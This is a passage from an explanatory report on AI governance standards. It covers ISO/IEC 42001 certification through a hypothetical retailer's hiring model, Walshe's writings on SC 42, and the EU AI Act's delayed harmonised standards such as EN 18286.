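| A.7.4 Data quality | Include | The retailer's records train the model |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Include | Applicants need a way to report unfair treatment |
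| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Include | The retailer has set goals for fairness and human review |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Include | The retailer depends on the supplier to retrain the model |

At the stage 2 audit, the auditor picks 20 rejected applications and finds that recruiters never read three of them. This failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. The retailer discovers that two new recruiters had not heard of the rule. It trains them, looks for the same problem in other branches and checks a month later that recruiters are doing the reviews. The auditor accepts the correction, and the certifier issues the certificate.

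The certificate shows that the retailer has defined processes for managing its AI and that an outside auditor found evidence that people follow them. It doesn't show that the model picks good employees or that the 90% ratio will hold for next year's applicants. It also doesn't show that the model treats older or disabled applicants fairly, which the retailer in this example never tested.

### Who has adopted ISO/IEC 42001

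Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic have obtained certification and are pushing their suppliers to get it too, according to Z/Yen's *Patrick Sullivan On The Certifier's View Of AI Standards And Regulation* (2026), the page for a podcast published that April. Sullivan is a vice president of A-LIGN, a compliance company, and sits on an ISO committee. He has a commercial interest in rising demand, and three large technology companies are weak evidence of how many smaller firms have followed.

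ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but it could spread faster than that suggests because suppliers may need the certificate to keep contracts with large customers. Z/Yen's summary also reports that some companies first mistook it for a security standard, and that others now misunderstand its relation to the EU AI Act, which regulates individual AI systems. The summary calls the need for better guidance urgent, especially on AI agents.

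### Can a company meet the standard with a bad model?

The main criticism of process standards is that a company can satisfy them without getting good results. In the example, if the retailer had set its limit at 50% instead of 80%, the original model would have passed at 60% and needed no treatment. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit of its own, though an auditor could ask whether 50% fitted the retailer's policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

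The AIQI Consortium's advice strengthens the criticism. According to the consortium, a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance structures. At that point an auditor has little or no performance to examine.

Defenders can reply that the standard does cover results. The organisation must monitor whether its controls work and revise any risk treatment that proves ineffective. Under the guidance in Annex B, it should also test the system against documented criteria, which can include acceptable error rates, and reconsider the intended use if the system doesn't meet them. This only partly answers the criticism, because the organisation still writes the criteria, but a company that records poor results and does nothing about them should fail its audit.

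Another defence is that different standards serve different purposes. Ashley Casovan of IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, wrote in 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 sets objectives for an organisation, while other standards set targets for the AI system (Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). No single error limit would suit both a recruitment tool and a medical scanner, so a standard for every industry has to leave such limits to other standards.

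That defence depends on the other standards being available, and many are unfinished. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed SC 42's series on testing AI and its framework for assessing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42007, as still in development. The AIQI Consortium says no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when it is retrained. For now, a customer who wants to know whether a particular model is accurate or fair has to ask for its test results as well as the certificate.

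## How has Walshe described SC 42 and its role in AI governance?

Walshe has often written and spoken in favour of standards, but his known publications and talks mention SC 42 only briefly. He treats the committee as one of many bodies whose standards make technologies work together and give people confidence in them. He also argues that standards support regulation, a claim that the European Union's experience with its AI Act only partly confirms.

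### The general case for standards

Walshe's fullest general argument for standards predates SC 42. He and Jane Kernan, a colleague in DCU's School of Computing, argued that standards make products more reliable, raise buyers' trust in them, and can be used by regulators to protect consumers. They also argued that standards allow devices from different makers to work together and companies to sell in more markets. Without standards, they warned, customers could be tied to one supplier.

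Their main example was GSM, the mobile phone standard developed under ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Its designers intended it for Europe, but networks elsewhere soon adopted it, so travellers could use their phones almost anywhere.

GSM shows the value of interoperability, but it is a poor comparison for SC 42's best-known standards. A phone that departs from the GSM specification may fail to connect, so its maker soon finds out. A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, and still run a biased model without any visible failure. Even the big data architecture that Walshe edited gives organisations a shared vocabulary, not an interface for connecting their systems.

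### The 2020 special issue

In 2020 Walshe edited an issue of the *Journal of ICT Standardization* on big data and AI. In his *Introduction to the Special Issue on: Big Data/AI Standardization*, he called standards "living documents" that evolve with technology. He wrote that companies put standards into their products and "confidence is what our customers get out". He used versions of that line in other work.

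The introduction doesn't mention SC 42. Its closest reference to AI governance is a summary of another team's paper on whether international standards for trustworthy AI can be based on human rights agreements. Walshe described this question but did not answer it.

*AI and Big Data Standardization* (Walshe, Casey and colleagues, 2020) goes through the 17 United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as hunger, health and climate. It mentions SC 42 once, alongside JTC 1's committees on cloud computing and the internet of things. Walshe and his colleagues argue that the rapid development of big data and AI "requires standardization, regulation and certification" if it is to bring social and environmental progress as well as economic growth. They also write that countries can use international standards in developing regulation, so Walshe was not proposing standards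 as a substitute for law.

The paper offers little evidence that standards produce the benefits it describes. Most of its examples, such as drones that help protect rhinos in Kenya, show that technology can be useful. In Myanmar, mobile subscriptions rose from about 1.24 million in 2011 to 61.14 million in 2018, but the paper attributes this to the government opening the market to private investment and competition. Many of the ISO standards in the paper concern subjects such as bribery and wastewater, not AI. Walshe and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody had yet carried out a comprehensive empirical study of the impact of standardising emerging technologies.

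There were also few AI standards to study. Ziegler (2020), in *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed seven organisations and found only three published standards by the third quarter of 2019. All three were on big data and came from WG 9, Walshe's group before SC 42. About half of the activities surveyed were studies of a field rather than attempts to write a standard.

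Ziegler also found that Europeans chaired 15 groups, the same number as non-Europeans, though none of the 15 came from eastern or south-eastern Europe. He took this as a sign of strong European guidance, with room for more European experts. Chairs are a weak measure of influence, however, and Ziegler could not count other European participants because only the groups' own members could see each other's nationalities. The survey was part of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that pays European experts to work on standards, so the project had an interest in finding room for more of them.

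### The 2021 landscape report

DCU was a partner in the next phase of StandICT.eu, which began in September 2020. Walshe chaired its expert advisory group and directed its European Observatory for ICT Standards (EUOS), a database of standards and current projects with working groups that report on particular technologies. He also chaired the working group on AI, whose report StandICT.eu (2021) announced in June 2021. Lindsay Frost, an engineer at the technology company NEC, edited the report, and Walshe was one of the two editors of its series.

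StandICT.eu's *Landscape of AI Standards* presents SC 42's projects as one body's output among many. They appear under "ISO/IEC", mixed with a few projects from other committees, in a list of about 11 pages. The list for ITU-T, the United Nations body for telecommunications standards, is twice as long. Each entry has a title, usually a summary from public sources, and one of ten categories. The 32 ISO/IEC entries fall into seven of them:

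| Category | Subjects include | ISO/IEC entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Roadmaps, political goals | 0 | – |
| Fundamental | Definitions, reference architectures | 13 | Big data reference architecture |
| Ethics | Trustworthiness, bias | 2 | AI risk management |
| Governance | Policy, liability | 2 | Governance of AI in organisations |
| Data | Quality, provenance | 6 | Data quality measures |
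| Security | Privacy, risk analysis | 3 | Functional safety |
| Algorithms | Machine learning methods | 5 | Robustness of neural networks |
| Protocols | Interoperability of information exchange | 0 | – |
| Life cycle management | Certification, testing | 0 | – |
| Citizen | Effects on society | 1 | Big data standards roadmap |

Walshe's case for standards relies heavily on interoperability, yet no ISO/IEC entry is in the interoperability category. This count is only a rough guide because some entries are in odd categories. For example, the roadmap for big data standards is under "Citizen", although "Analysis" expressly covers roadmaps, and a project on AI life cycle processes is under "Fundamental".

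ISO/IEC 42001, then a new project, is also listed under "Fundamental", with a short description that does not indicate what the standard would require. The report does not present it as more important than the other documents listed there. By design, the report does not rank documents, and it leaves the question of which are most suitable to a later gap analysis.

The list also contains mistakes. SC 42's reports on bias and on trustworthiness each appear twice, under different categories. One entry describes the trustworthiness report as unfinished, although its title gives 2020 as the publication year. Part 2 of the big data series, for which Walshe was lead editor, has 2018 in its title and 2020 as its publication date. StandICT.eu asked readers to report errors so it could correct the database.

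In a brief published comment on the report, Walshe called the standards landscape a "dynamic ecosystem of ecosystems" and said that regular surveys were crucial for keeping up with it. In the report's introduction, Frost raised questions such as how to detect bias in training data and whether general tests could work for every use of AI. Kilian Gross, who headed an AI unit at the European Commission, wrote in the foreword that standards reflecting "the European perspective" were essential to support the EU's new rules, which the Commission had proposed that April. Walshe's comment does not address Frost's questions or Gross's argument.

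### Talks in 2021 and 2022

Walshe spoke about EUOS at a 2021 conference of the Society for Standards Professionals. He said that with so many standards organisations, "the key is collaboration and not duplication", and that he wanted to bring experts together instead of creating new working groups (ADAPT Centre, *ADAPT Academic Speaks on Supporting International Standards Development*, 2021).

Walshe's latest known reference to SC 42 is in a 2022 set of slides, *AI and Data Governance and Standards* (Walshe, 2022), which includes a slide headed "SC42". He defined a standard as "an agreed way of doing something" and wrote "Standardization = Interoperability". He used "governance" mainly to mean data governance, which he called "inextricably linked" to data standardisation. He discussed the EU's Data Governance Act and Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data between organisations. The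 slides' text mentions neither the proposed AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001.

The slides also list Brian McAuliffe as JTC 1's liaison officer to the European Commission. The NSAI's remark about an Irish expert in that role in 2021 may therefore refer to McAuliffe rather than Walshe.

No known later paper or talk by Walshe discusses SC 42, and none from any year discusses ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's most widely known standard.

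### Why the EU asked for its own standards

The EU's AI Act is a good test of Walshe's view that standards support regulation, because the Act relies on standards. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as for human oversight and data quality, and harmonised standards turn these into technical specifications. A system that complies with a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of showing otherwise.

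Only three recognised European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can write such standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and record keeping. The two organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit. But SC 42 writes for countries with different laws, and its standards do not have to match the AI Act. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, whose goals and definitions, in its view, do not align with the Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. It therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

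ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ mainly in purpose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own objectives and limits on risk. EN 18286 is meant to help organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, comply with the Act (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). The Commission also requires a harmonised standard to have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

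The AI Act generally treats tools that screen job applicants, like the model the retailer bought, as high-risk. The supplier could use EN 18286 to show that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give either company a presumption of conformity, though some of the same procedures and records might help with both standards.

An international standard does not gain this legal effect even when Europe adopts it. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk, has a European edition, but JTC 21 still had to write a separate risk management standard for the Act. Some of what Walshe might call duplication is therefore hard to avoid, since a regulator may still need a text that follows its own law even if a worldwide committee supplies shared terms and methods.

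### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, April 2025, and a second one that August. In July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as toys.

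EN 18286 was the first standard ready. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost three and a half years after the original request. As of October, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

Standards can therefore delay regulation as well as support it. Companies also need time to apply a standard once it is finished. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute based on interviews with 23 AI providers in the EU. The study found the timetable then in force unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. Both sponsors have ties to the AI industry, which stood to gain from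 a delay, but the missed deadlines give the finding some support.

Some of the trouble came from inside CEN and CENELEC. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated disputes there over working methods, participation rules and governance, as experts came under pressure to meet the Act's original deadline of August 2026. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium and contributed to the 2021 landscape report. The Commission has since proposed a new law to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the think tank OpenForum Europe.

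By October 2026, the Commission had also not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who takes part

Critics argue that industry has too much influence over AI standards. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay its staff to attend far more easily than a charity can. If the standard has legal force, the companies that helped write it have also helped decide what counts as obeying the law.

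Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained about the AI Act's standards to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. In its reply, the European Commission said the group was concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Outsiders have for some time had trouble seeing who takes part in standards work, as Ziegler found when he tried to measure European participation.

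Defenders can point out that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). StandICT.eu has given more than €7 million in public money to over 900 European experts, and other Commission grants can pay for wider participation. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before citing it.

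The legal check is the strongest of these safeguards because a public authority makes the final decision on whether a standard gains legal effect. The grants are modest, averaging less than €8,000 per expert, and ANEC's seat does not show how often the other experts accepted its proposals. SC 42's standards do not get this check unless a regulator decides to use them.

The same concern applies to the separate standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned in 2026 for the most capable AI models. It could write requirements specifically for those models, whereas SC 42's main standards cover AI of every kind. In SC 42, countries vote on the final text. The objection about industry influence would be stronger for the new body if the companies that build the models controlled its decisions.
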